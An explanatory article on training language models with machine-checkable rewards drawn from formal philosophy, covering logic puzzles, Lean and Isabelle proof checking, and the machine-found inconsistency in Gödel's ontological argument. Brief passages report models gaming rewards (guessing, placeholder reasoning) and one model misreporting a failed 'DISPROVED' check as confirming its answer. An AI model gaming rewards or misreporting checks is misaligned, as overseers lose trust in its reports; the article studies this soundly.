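# Formal philosophy as a source of machine-checkable training signal for AI

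## Which parts of philosophy a machine can check, and why that matters for training

Formal philosophy is philosophy done with the tools of logic, probability and decision theory. Philosophers using these tools write arguments as lists of formulas and turn theories of rational choice into rules for computing which act to choose. A computer program can often check answers to problems stated in this form. AI developers now train language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) partly on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the models have become very good at both. Philosophy offers few ready-made problems of this kind. Formal philosophy could supply more, and the hope is that training on them would make a model reason better about philosophy in general.

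A program can check what follows from a set of assumptions, but it can't determine which assumptions to accept, and much of philosophy is argument about that.

### Valid arguments and sound ones

Here is a short argument from ethics. Anything that has moral standing (counts morally for its own sake) can suffer. No plant can suffer. So no plant has moral standing.

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The argument about plants is valid. If a plant had moral standing, then by the first premise it could suffer, which the second premise rules out. One can see this without knowing any botany or holding any view in ethics. Whether the argument is sound is disputed, because some environmental ethicists hold that a living thing can count morally without feeling anything. They will reject the first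 premise even when shown a proof that the conclusion follows from it. But because the argument is valid, they must reject that premise if they accept that plants cannot suffer and still want to give plants moral standing.

If we reverse that premise, so that whatever can suffer has moral standing, the argument sounds much the same but is no longer valid. We can see this by imagining a world that contains only a plant, which cannot suffer but has moral standing. The new first premise is true there because nothing in that world can suffer. The second premise is also true, but the conclusion is false. A situation with true premises and a false conclusion is called a countermodel, and one is enough to show that an argument is invalid.

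### Proof assistants and model finders

Before software can help, someone has to translate the prose into a formal language. This translation, or formalisation, turns the valid version into three lines:

- ∀x (Standing(x) → CanSuffer(x))
- ∀x (Plant(x) → ¬CanSuffer(x))
- therefore ∀x (Plant(x) → ¬Standing(x))

Here ∀x means "for every thing x", the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle/HOL, is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. A proof with one bad step fails, however well it reads.

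A model finder searches for a small situation in which a given set of statements are all true. If the statements are the premises and the denial of the conclusion, any such situation is a countermodel. For the reversed argument, the search would find the one-plant world almost immediately. If the statements are the premises alone, finding such a situation shows that they are consistent. Nitpick, a model finder that comes with Isabelle, can do both kinds of search.

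If the program finds no countermodel, the argument may still be invalid. The program tries worlds with one thing in them, then two, then three, up to some limit, and some statements are true together only in infinite worlds. For example, no finite world satisfies all three of these statements: everything has something greater than it, nothing is greater than itself, and if one thing is greater than a second and the second is greater than a third, the first is greater than the third. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing also proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every argument in first-order logic (the language of the formulas above), whether it is valid. Anyone who builds training problems therefore has to use only those for which a program can find a proof or a countermodel in reasonable time.

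### Four kinds of check

Between them, these tools and ordinary calculation give four checks that a training program can use.

When a proof assistant accepts a proof, the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises, barring a bug in the checker. The premises may still be false, or the formulas may not capture what the prose meant. The premises may also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows from them. Models in 2026 already write machine-checked proofs of research mathematics, so for philosophy, finding a statement worth proving and premises worth accepting is now harder than writing the proof.

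A countermodel proves that the premises, as written, do not entail the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. Authors also often rely on a premise that seemed too obvious to write down, and adding it can remove the countermodel. For example, a defender of the reversed argument might add that only things that can suffer have moral standing. That is the first premise of the original argument, so the dispute returns to that argument.

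Other problems have an answer that a program can compute and compare with the model's. Suppose someone is deciding whether to clear a meadow. She gives 10% credence to a moral view on which clearing it does 50 units of harm to the plants, and 90% to a view on which it does 5 units of good. Her rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value. Clearing the meadow scores 0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5 and leaving it alone scores 0, so under her rule she should leave it alone. A program can mark that answer right or wrong, but the mark doesn't settle whether she should maximise expected value across moral theories, whether the units of two such theories are comparable, or where the 10% came from. A program can check answers about what a named decision theory recommends, or what probability a stated rule assigns, in the same way.

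The last check needs no answer key because it compares several answers with one another. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one instance of a model gives the probability of some claim A, and another instance of the same model gives the probability that A and B are both true. The second number should not be higher than the first. If it is, the answers are inconsistent, whatever the true probabilities are. However, absurd answers can still pass if they are consistent. For example, a model passes if it is 99% sure that grass suffers and 98% sure that grass suffers and resents being cut.

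### From a check to a training signal

A verifiable reward is a training score that a program assigns by checking the output, without a human or a trained model rating its quality. The usual alternative is a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences that scores outputs no program can check.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used both checking programs and reward models, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, code and logic, a program compared final answers with the known ones or ran the code against test cases. The accuracy of a model trained only in this way rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition for American high-school students. DeepSeek did not use reward models for these tasks because of reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. It used reward models for general requests, which it had no program to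 check, but only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps of its last training stage, because it found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. A reward model would be the natural way to score a philosophy essay, but one would expect it to score persuasive but wrong essays too highly.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that verifiable rewards are often less noisy than human preferences, but that successes may be rare and the score usually captures only a narrow notion of quality.

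Rarity matters because of how the score changes the model. DeepSeek's method, which many others have adopted, is a group-relative update: the training program samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The adjustment for each answer, called its advantage, is

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose a model tries four times to prove the conclusion about plants, and Lean accepts one of the four proofs. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25, and their standard deviation, which measures how much they differ, is about 0.43. The accepted proof gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each rejected one gets about −0.58. Training makes the accepted proof more likely and the other three less likely. Because the same advantage applies to every word of an answer, training reinforces a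 pointless detour in the accepted proof as much as the steps the proof needed.

If Lean accepts all four or rejects all four, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the whole update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.43 for one success in four, 0.5 for an even split, and zero for a unanimous group. If each answer has probability p of being right, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight.

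*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a far worse case, in which a small model answered 0.08% of school mathematics questions correctly without worked examples in its prompt. All eight answers in a group were wrong 99.4% of the time. Adding three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then provided a useful training signal.

Philosophical problems are useful for training only if the model sometimes gets them right and sometimes wrong. Textbook syllogisms are too easy for current models, and a problem the model never solves is no more useful, however deep it is. Formal problems help here because a program can generate thousands of them and make them harder by adding premises or lengthening the shortest proof. *VeriLogic* (2026) describes a training method for logic puzzles stated in ordinary language, in which Lean checks the model's reasoning,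 with gains in accuracy on six benchmarks.

### Why philosophy might fall behind

Models do best on tasks where feedback is easy to get. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at how AI companies use them internally. According to its *June 2026 progress report*, AI agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but do significantly worse when a task calls for strategic judgment. Cooper and colleagues report a similar split on tasks closer to philosophy. The best model correctly answers 98% of their decision-theory questions that have set answers, while models remain well below the estimated ceiling at rating open-ended arguments. This comparison is only suggestive, because the questions with set answers may be easier.

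In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why some research is hard to check by sorting research according to how people evaluate it. Some work has a number to improve. Most science lacks a single number but can be checked with experiments, formal methods such as mathematical proof, or both. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, with no later result to show who was right. Philosophy is his leading example. The definition depends only on how the work is evaluated, so Einstein's relativity does not count, even though it was a conceptual breakthrough, because predictions and mathematics could test it. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual research, given how long their disagreements last, though he allows that philosophers agree reasonably well on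 which work is good.

By this definition, checking whether a philosophical argument is valid is not conceptual research, though deciding whether its premises are true usually is. A verifiable reward for philosophy therefore covers validity checking, the part that Carlsmith worries about least.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, has raised the worry for longer. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) describes moving from probability puzzles to decision theory, finding a full solution in neither, and then asking how philosophy makes progress. He could find almost nobody else working on whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy. In a 2023 remark quoted in *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he expects AI to lag in philosophy because people understand how science works much better than how philosophy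 works. The two seem to use different methods, and it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. The research organisation Forethought interviewed him in 2026 and asked, among other things, whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, by Carlsmith, gives manipulation as a concrete example of the danger. A highly capable AI will have ways of influencing people that no human has had, and it will have to judge which of them are manipulative in cases that people may be unable to follow. Making those judgments is philosophical work, because it requires extending an unclear concept to new cases.

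Others expect AI to gain philosophical skill along with its other abilities. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* argues that if he is right, AI that can automate the sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, although the post considers Dai more likely to be right. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog argues by analogy with evolution that training machines for general intelligence might also teach them some philosophy. Being right about the nature of time did not help our ancestors have more children, yet selection for general intelligence produced creatures that know some philosophy.

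The analogy assumes that humans have philosophical knowledge, but one of the essay's examples is the answer to the Sleeping Beauty probability puzzle, on which philosophers still disagree. Bentham's Bulldog is unsure of the conclusion. Better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more coherent, and a system that began with the wrong intuitions could reason its way to a consistent set of mistakes.

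Carlsmith also expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of good philosophy eventually, and worries more about whether it will be disposed to do it. But he thinks the timing could matter a great deal, because people will rely on earlier and weaker systems for work on AI safety. He lists logic and mathematics among the skills worth training in the meantime, because philosophy draws on them.

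## Rewarding valid deduction

The simplest way to train a model in deduction is to give it puzzles that state all their premises and reward it for working out what follows. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, did this with puzzles about an island where everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, and both halves of his "if and only if" would be false. That would make his whole statement true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave, her statement is false, and Oliver is a knight.

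A program generated the puzzles and guaranteed that each had exactly one solution, which made answers easy to check. A response earned 2 points for identifying everyone correctly and lost 1.5 for a mistake, or 2 if the program could not find an answer in it. It also gained or lost a point depending on its layout. After training on fewer than 5,000 puzzles, a small model with 7 billion parameters improved its accuracy from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight people, which were larger than any in training, its accuracy rose from 1% to 67%.

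Under the first version of the rules, the model found ways to score without reasoning. It guessed repeatedly, or filled the space for its reasoning with the phrase "thinking process here". Xie and colleagues tightened the layout rules to prevent this, but the program still didn't check whether the reasoning supported the answer.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

A guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, and a bad argument can also reach the right answer. A reward for the final answer gives these cases the same score as a proof. The group-relative update then reinforces the bad steps along with the good ones.

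In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often a model reaches right answers through invalid reasoning. They used ProverQA, a collection of logic problems written as short stories about people. Rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model for right answers raised its accuracy on the hard problems from 46% to 91%, but the share of responses with both a right answer and valid reasoning rose only from 9% to 22%. The paper calls this share "soundness", though it doesn't measure whether the premises are true. A larger language model judged the reasoning, and it could be wrong. Chen and colleagues checked ten of its verdicts on the model rewarded for right answers by hand and agreed with all of them. Only one of those ten responses was free of errors.

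Some of these errors are easy to miss because the conclusions sound reasonable even though they don't follow from the premises. In one problem, the model inferred that a character called Miracle was not self-centred and concluded that she was selfless, though no premise connected the two. In another, Alvaro faced adversity and was either staying motivated or pursuing his goals, and the model concluded that he had overcome the challenge.

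Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, used a formal check instead of a judge and found the same problem. In responses that reached the right answer, 39.3% of the steps failed the check, compared with 52.4% in responses that reached a wrong one. Errors in translating the steps into formulas may account for some of these failures. Even so, the gap is small enough that a right answer is weak evidence of good reasoning.

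### One training loop from start to finish

The method in *VeriLogic* rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. One example problem is about a man called Elian. He loves culture, everyone who loves culture travels widely, and everyone who travels widely becomes experienced. If Elian is experienced, he is not both unrefined and sophisticated. He is sophisticated, and he either is unrefined or has good taste. He doesn't have both good taste and bad taste. The question is whether Elian has bad taste.

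Before training, a language model translates the problem into Lean. Each premise becomes an axiom, such as ∀x (LovesCulture(x) → TravelsWidely(x)), and the question becomes a target statement P, here BadTaste(Elian). The correct answer is "true" if P follows from the premises, "false" if ¬P follows, and "unknown" if neither does.

The model in training then writes three short arguments, which the paper calls paths: one for P, one for ¬P, and one for the view that the premises settle neither. Each path first states whether the premises support its conclusion, then gives the reasoning. If the model claims that P or ¬P follows, it must include a Lean proof. After the three paths, it gives a final answer.

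Lean checks the proofs. The proof of ¬P for Elian starts from his love of culture, which implies that he travels widely and is experienced, and therefore that he is not both unrefined and sophisticated. He is sophisticated, so he is not unrefined. The remaining possibility is that he has good taste, which rules out bad taste, so the correct answer is "false".

The training program now computes one global reward for the whole response and a separate reward for each path:

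- global reward = a × (answer correct) + f × (layout valid)
- path reward = p × (verdict correct) + v × (proof accepted) + c × (consistent)

Each bracket is 1 or 0, and the letters are weights. A verdict is correct if it matches the answer key. A path is consistent if its verdict matches the final answer and, for the first two paths, Lean's result. The "unknown" path has no proof, so its reward omits the middle term.

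The program samples eight responses to each problem and computes advantages as in the group-relative update. It does this once for the global reward and once for each kind of path, so that an argument for ¬P competes only with other arguments for ¬P. It then adds the two together:

advantage of a word = global advantage + λ × advantage of the path containing it

Here λ is another weight. Words outside the paths, including the final answer, get only the global advantage.

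Suppose there are four responses to the Elian problem, all with a valid layout, and every weight is 1. The table shows what happens to the words in the path for ¬P.

| Response | Global reward | Path reward | Global advantage | Path advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "false", proof accepted | 2 | 3 | +0.87 | +1.31 | +2.17 |
| Answers "false", proof rejected | 2 | 1 | +0.87 | −0.78 | +0.08 |
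| Answers "unknown", proof accepted | 1 | 2 | −0.87 | +0.26 | −0.60 |
| Answers "unknown", no proof | 1 | 1 | −0.87 | −0.78 | −1.65 |

(The standard deviation here divides by one less than the number of responses, which makes the advantages a little smaller than the earlier formula would.)

With the global reward alone, training would reinforce the rejected proof in the second row as strongly as the accepted one in the first. Adding the path reward removes almost all reinforcement of the rejected proof. The third response contains a correct proof but doesn't use it in the final answer. Training still discourages that proof, but much less than it discourages the last response.

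### What the gains came from

*VeriLogic* reports results for three small open models on six sets of problems. Each cell shows the original model's accuracy in per cent, followed by its accuracy with the full method.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiLogic | 92.7 → 96.7 | 81.7 → 92.3 | 55.3 → 61.0 |
| ProofWriter | 85.3 → 96.7 | 69.7 → 94.0 | 45.7 → 60.7 |
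| FOLIO | 88.0 → 94.5 | 73.5 → 88.0 | 57.0 → 68.0 |
| ProverQA | 89.3 → 95.3 | 69.3 → 82.7 | 48.3 → 62.7 |
| LogiQA | 91.7 → 96.7 | 83.7 → 93.7 | 58.7 → 64.7 |
| e-SNLI | 93.0 → 99.3 | 82.3 → 92.0 | 74.0 → 87.3 |
| Average | 90.0 → 96.5 | 76.7 → 90.4 | 56.5 → 67.4 |

Training accounts for only part of these gains. The full method also lets the model use Lean's error messages to repair a failed proof up to three times during the test, while the original models had no chance to repair theirs.

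In the paper's tests of Qwen3-8B, giving the untrained model the Lean translation along with the prose raised its average from 80.7% to 90.0%, the largest single gain. Training with the global reward raised it to 92.7%, adding the path rewards raised it to 93.7%, and repairs during the test raised it to 96.5%.

The paper also reports training with random rewards, which still raised the average to 91.9%. Random scores contain no information about logic, so something else must have caused the rise, perhaps practice with the required layout. The genuine global reward beat the random one by only 0.76 points, or roughly 13 of the 1,700 test problems, and the path rewards added about another point. Rewarding correct logic therefore made a small difference for this model, although a model that starts at 90% has little room to improve.

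The path rewards influence what the model learns. Swapping the advantages between the paths for P and ¬P lowered accuracy to 72.8%.

### Other ways to reward the steps

*VeriLogic* checks a whole proof at a time, whereas Xu, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *LogicReward*, score each step of an argument written in ordinary prose. They collected eight responses to each of about 6,000 problems and split every response into steps, each with its premises and an inference. Each step gets one score for how closely its premises match those given in the problem, measured by similarity of wording and meaning. Isabelle provides a second score, 1 if the inference is valid and 0 if the check fails. The average over all the steps makes up half of the response's score, and the correctness of the final answer makes up the other half. They then train the model to imitate the highest-scoring response to each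 problem, and train it further to prefer that response to the lowest-scoring one.

Prose arguments usually leave some assumptions unstated, so a language model first adds the ones each step relies on, for example that "Dad" and "Father" mean the same thing. This stops Isabelle from rejecting steps that any reader would accept. The risk is that the model can make almost any inference valid by adding the right premise. The model is instructed to add assumptions that are reasonable in context, but Isabelle can't check whether they are.

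The scoring has another weakness. If the translation of a step is ungrammatical, Isabelle can't evaluate it, so the step is scored by the model's average confidence in its own words. A step that nobody can formalise may then score close to 1 if the model is confident in it, while a clear step that fails the check scores 0.

Even so, the method worked better than the alternatives Xu and colleagues tried. It raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on eight benchmarks from 60.4% to 71.4%. With the same model and source problems, scoring responses with a trained reward model gave 66.0%, and using GPT-4o to pick the best and worst gave 60.2%. Leaving out Isabelle's score lowered accuracy by 8.9 points. The gain for Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, was 3.2 points.

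Chen and colleagues avoid the translation problem by giving the model the premises as formulas. In their method, PRoSFI, the model follows its prose reasoning with a list of small steps. Each step includes a conclusion written as a formula, the rule that yields it, and the earlier lines it depends on, with a limit of four. An automatic prover then checks each step. Writing these steps is much easier for a small model than writing Lean proofs. When the same model was asked for full Lean proofs, only 14% of its responses to the hard problems earned the top reward.

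The reward has four levels:

- 1.0 if the answer is right and every step passes
- 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the layout is correct
- 0 otherwise

A response with one bad step therefore loses 70% of its reward. On the hard ProverQA problems, 76% of responses had both a right answer and valid reasoning under this reward, compared with 22% under the answer-only reward. Accuracy was about the same, at 93% compared with 91%. On knights-and-knaves puzzles with eight people, the share of responses with valid reasoning rose from 48% to 81%. This is the clearest evidence that rewarding steps changes how a model reasons, since the two versions differed far more in their reasoning than in their answers.

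Cao and colleagues instead use formal checks during reasoning. Their model pauses to write a short program that tests a step, then reads the result before it continues. Many of these programs call Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. To test a conclusion, the model can use Z3 to search for a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. If Z3 proves that no such case exists, the conclusion follows.

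In this method, the results of the checks give the model information but don't affect its reward. The reward depends on the final answer and on the response's layout, length and number of checks. A badly malformed response scores lower than a wrong answer. A model that ignores a failed check and still gets the right answer loses no reward. In one case, the model had to find the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). The model proposed 81, ran a muddled test that printed "DISPROVED", and then wrote that on closer inspection the test had confirmed its answer. The method would have penalized the wrong answer but not the misreported test.

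The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9% on six benchmarks of logical, mathematical and general reasoning, against 37.0% for one trained on the same problems without formal checks. The model had already reached 49.8% before reinforcement learning, by imitating worked examples that included checks, and the reward added only 2.1 points. So the experiment is stronger evidence for giving a model a solver and teaching it to call it than for using formal checks as a reward.

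### Why "does not follow" is harder to certify

All these methods are better at rewarding a proof than at rewarding a correct refusal to draw a conclusion, partly because of logic itself.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid argument in first-order logic has a proof. A program could therefore check all possible proofs one by one, shortest first, and would eventually find a proof of any valid argument, though it might take longer than anyone can wait. The search may go on forever if the argument is invalid, and failing to find a proof so far never shows that none exists.

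No search can recognise every invalid argument. If one could, we could run it alongside the search for proofs, and one of the two would always stop. Together they would determine whether any argument is valid, which Church and Turing proved impossible. A model finder can show that many arguments are invalid, but not those whose only countermodels are infinite.

*VeriLogic* does not check a proof when the model answers "unknown". Lean can confirm that P follows or that ¬P follows, but if it rejects both proofs, that doesn't show that neither follows, because the model may have written two bad proofs. The reward for "unknown" therefore relies on the answer key, which is less reliable for these problems than for the others. A "true" or "false" problem enters the collection only after Lean has accepted a proof of its answer, whereas an "unknown" problem needs only a translation that Lean can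 read. Some of the original collections had no "unknown" label, and a stronger language model helped assign it.

A mistake in the answer key would teach the model to give up too soon. Suppose the key lists P as "unknown", but P does follow and a response proves it. That response loses the points for a correct answer. If all the weights are 1, its path for P also scores no higher than the same path in a response that gave up, because the point for the accepted proof only offsets the point lost on the verdict.

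For many puzzles, a model finder could supply the missing check on "unknown" answers. Without the premise that Elian is sophisticated, he could be unrefined and unsophisticated with bad taste, or he could be refined with good taste and not bad taste. Both situations fit the remaining premises. One is a counterexample to P and the other to ¬P, so neither follows and "unknown" is correct. Certifying that answer requires both situations, because each rules out only one conclusion. The search is sure to succeed in this puzzle because every predicate describes one thing at a time. An invalid argument of that kind always has a finite countermodel, and with the puzzle's seven predicates it needs at most 128 things. This guarantee no longer holds when an argument uses relations such as "causes" or "is better than" without restriction, as philosophical arguments often do.

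Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, reward models for finding counterexamples in mathematics. They start from a theorem with a known proof, remove one of its hypotheses, and ask the model for a case where the remaining hypotheses hold but the conclusion fails. The model must also prove in Lean that its case works. Removing hypotheses produced about 575,000 problems, though some may have no solution, because a theorem can remain true without a hypothesis that its proof used.

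The model often finds nothing, so there is a smaller reward for partial progress. Any counterexample must violate the hypothesis that was removed, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. A model that proves this much about its proposed case gets some credit:

reward = α × (counterexample proved) + (1 − α) × (removed hypothesis shown false)

Each bracket is again 1 or 0, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The trained model's first-attempt success rate was 47% to 74% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest competitor's.

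The same recipe would work on philosophical arguments. If the argument about plants loses the premise that no plant can suffer, any countermodel must contain a plant that can suffer and has moral standing, because only the removed premise ruled that out. An exercise like this teaches a model which premise the conclusion depends on. Philosophers need to know this to resist an argument.

### How close the puzzles come to philosophy

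These rewards train a model to recognize what follows from stated premises and, less reliably, to reject what doesn't. PRoSFI doesn't train the second skill directly, because Chen and colleagues left out every problem whose correct answer was "uncertain". Their model learned to avoid invalid steps, but in every remaining problem one of the two possible conclusions followed from the premises.

The benchmark problems are very different from the arguments philosophers write. LogiQA comes from Chinese civil-service exams, and e-SNLI asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. ProofWriter and ProverQA use automatically generated facts and rules. FOLIO is closer to ordinary writing, since people wrote its problems using real-world knowledge. *VeriLogic* also kept only problems with a Lean translation that passed its checks, so its results don't cover arguments that are hard to translate.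 Many philosophical arguments are hard to translate because they leave premises unstated or use a word in two senses. Others concern what is possible or necessary and need more than first-order logic.

The puzzles may also be too easy to teach the best models much. OpenAI's o3-mini already averaged 94% on the knights-and-knaves puzzles in Xie and colleagues' early 2025 comparison. Adding people or requiring longer proofs would make the puzzles harder, but philosophical arguments are rarely hard for those reasons. Many have only a few premises, and checking their validity is quick once someone has written them as formulas.

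The puzzle about Miracle comes closer to philosophical work. Whether someone who isn't self-centred is therefore selfless is a conceptual question, and a philosopher might argue for either answer. The puzzle contains no premise connecting the two concepts, so the inference fails. A model that learns not to draw it has learned to notice a missing premise, which is useful in reading philosophy, but it hasn't practised working out whether the premise is true.

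## Gödel's ontological argument in a theorem prover

Ontological arguments try to derive the existence of God from a definition of God. Anselm of Canterbury gave the first famous one in the eleventh century, and Leibniz later objected that such an argument is incomplete without a proof that God is possible. The logician Kurt Gödel worked for decades on a version that includes this proof. Gödel's argument is now the best-documented case of metaphysics checked by machine.

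Benzmüller and Scott (2025) recount in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* that Gödel asked his fellow logician Dana Scott in spring 1970 to preserve some notes and keep them confidential. Scott nevertheless presented a slightly modified version of the argument in a seminar, and word spread quickly. A manuscript later found among Gödel's papers, also dated 1970, lacks a clause that Scott's version includes in one definition. Philosophers discussed the argument for decades before a theorem prover showed that, without this clause, Gödel's axioms contradict each other.

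### The definitions and axioms

The argument is about properties, some of which Gödel calls positive. He doesn't define "positive" beyond remarking that he means it in a moral aesthetic sense, so its meaning comes mostly from the axioms. In the formulas below, P(φ) means that the property φ is positive, □ means "necessarily", ◇ means "possibly", ∃x means "there is an x such that", ∧ means "and" and ↔ means "if and only if".

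Scott's version has three definitions:

- A being is Godlike if it has every positive property: G(x) ↔ ∀φ(P(φ) → φ(x))
- A property is an essence of a being if the being has it and it necessarily implies every property the being has: Ess(φ, x) ↔ φ(x) ∧ ∀ψ(ψ(x) → □∀y(φ(y) → ψ(y)))
- A being has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence: NE(x) ↔ ∀φ(Ess(φ, x) → □∃y φ(y))

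It also has five axioms:

- Exactly one of a property and its negation is positive: P(¬φ) ↔ ¬P(φ)
- Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive: (P(φ) ∧ □∀x(φ(x) → ψ(x))) → P(ψ)
- Being Godlike is positive: P(G)
- Positive properties are necessarily positive: P(φ) → □P(φ)
- Necessary existence is positive: P(NE)

Gödel's manuscript differs in two ways. Its definition of essence leaves out φ(x), so a being's essence need not be a property it has. Gödel also assumes that any two positive properties have a positive conjunction, with a footnote extending this to "any number of summands", instead of assuming that being Godlike is positive. Being Godlike is the conjunction of all the positive properties, so the extended assumption implies that it is positive.

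The proof begins by showing that, for any positive property, something could have it. Suppose φ is positive but nothing could have it. Then φ necessarily implies every property, because nothing could have φ and lack the other property. So φ implies its own negation, which must then also be positive. But a property and its negation can't both be positive. Being Godlike is positive, so a Godlike being is possible.

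Suppose that a Godlike being exists. All its properties are positive, because if it had one that wasn't, the negation of that property would be positive and the being would have both. Positive properties are necessarily positive, so any Godlike being in any possible situation would have all of them. Being Godlike is therefore an essence of this being. Necessary existence is positive, so the being has it too, and there must therefore be something Godlike.

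Gödel first derives that a Godlike being is possible and that, if one exists, one necessarily exists. Concluding that one necessarily exists, □∃x G(x), takes a further step that depends on the rules for "possibly" and "necessarily".

### Writing necessity without a symbol for it

The formulas in Gödel's argument quantify over properties, and positivity is a property of properties. Unlike first-order logic, higher-order logic, the language of Isabelle/HOL, allows both, but it lacks the modal operators □ and ◇.

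*Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2014) treats a proposition as a function from possible worlds to truth values. For example, the proposition that it is raining is the function that returns "true" for worlds where it is raining and "false" for the others. A property is then a function from things to propositions, and positivity is a function from properties to propositions.

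"Necessarily" becomes a quantifier over worlds. If R(w, v) means that world v is possible from the standpoint of world w, or accessible from it, the definitions are:

- (□p)(w) = ∀v(R(w, v) → p(v))
- (◇p)(w) = ∃v(R(w, v) ∧ p(v))
- p is valid if ∀w p(w)

The conclusion that a Godlike being necessarily exists turns into

∀w∀v(R(w, v) → ∃x G(x)(v)).

This is an ordinary formula of higher-order logic, so existing provers and model finders can work on it without modification.

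Modal logics, the logics of possibility and necessity, differ in what they assume about accessibility between worlds. K, the weakest standard one, assumes nothing about it. KB assumes that accessibility is symmetric, so if v is accessible from w, then w is accessible from v. S4 assumes that every world is accessible from itself, and that if v is accessible from w and u is accessible from v, then u is accessible from w. S5 makes all three assumptions. Each assumption is a separate line in the encoding, so researchers can test an argument in a different logic by adding or deleting lines.

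The encoding can also express things that the modal language can't, such as a proposition that is true in exactly one world. A proof that relied on such a proposition might not be a proof in the modal logic Gödel had in mind. In *Proofs Without Nominals*, Benzmüller (2026) showed that every statement he and Scott had proved in 2025 has a proof that avoids this problem.

### The contradiction in the 1970 manuscript

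The contradiction comes from the empty property, a property that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself. It necessarily implies every other property, because nothing can have it and lack another property. Under Gödel's 1970 definition, a property only needs to imply everything true of a being to count as that being's essence, so the empty property is an essence of everything.

If a being has necessary existence, then for each of its essences there must be something with that essence. One of those essences is not being identical to itself, so there must be something that is not identical to itself. But necessary existence is positive, and every positive property is one that something could have, so there is a possible world v containing a being with necessary existence. In every world accessible from v, something is then not identical to itself, which is absurd.

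The remaining possibility is that no world is accessible from v. Everything is then necessary in v, because there is no accessible world where it could fail, so every property necessarily implies every other. Since necessary existence is positive in v, every property is positive there, including both a property and its negation. The axiom about negations rules that out, so the axioms are inconsistent even in K.

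LEO-II, an automatic prover for higher-order logic, found the contradiction in Gödel's argument in about 7.5 seconds when Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo gave it only the three axioms and two definitions involved. When they gave it all the axioms and definitions, it ran out of time. The key step was to introduce the empty property, which LEO-II did by blind guessing, according to *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019). It has a rule for substituting certain simple expressions for a property variable, whether or not anything in the formulas suggests them. *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2016) called the result a success story for AI in metaphysics.

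In 1995, the philosopher Robert Adams noticed that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything, and that unwelcome conclusions follow, but he didn't point out that Gödel's axioms were inconsistent.

Scott's version avoids the problem because it requires a being to have its own essence. Nothing has the empty property, so that property can't be the essence of anything, and the derivation can't start. Scott added the requirement because it seemed natural, without knowing what it prevented. Gödel had included it in some of his earlier notes, and nobody knows whether he left it out of the 1970 manuscript on purpose.

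The model finder Nitpick confirmed that Scott's axioms are consistent by finding a world with only one object in which they are all true. That object could be a pebble. If we call a property positive exactly when the pebble has it, all five axioms are true and the pebble is Godlike by definition. Consistency therefore shows very little about whether the axioms are true of anything we would call God.

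### The argument needs less than S5

Gödel's argument was usually discussed in S5, and some philosophers objected that S5 assumes too much. The provers showed that KB is enough.

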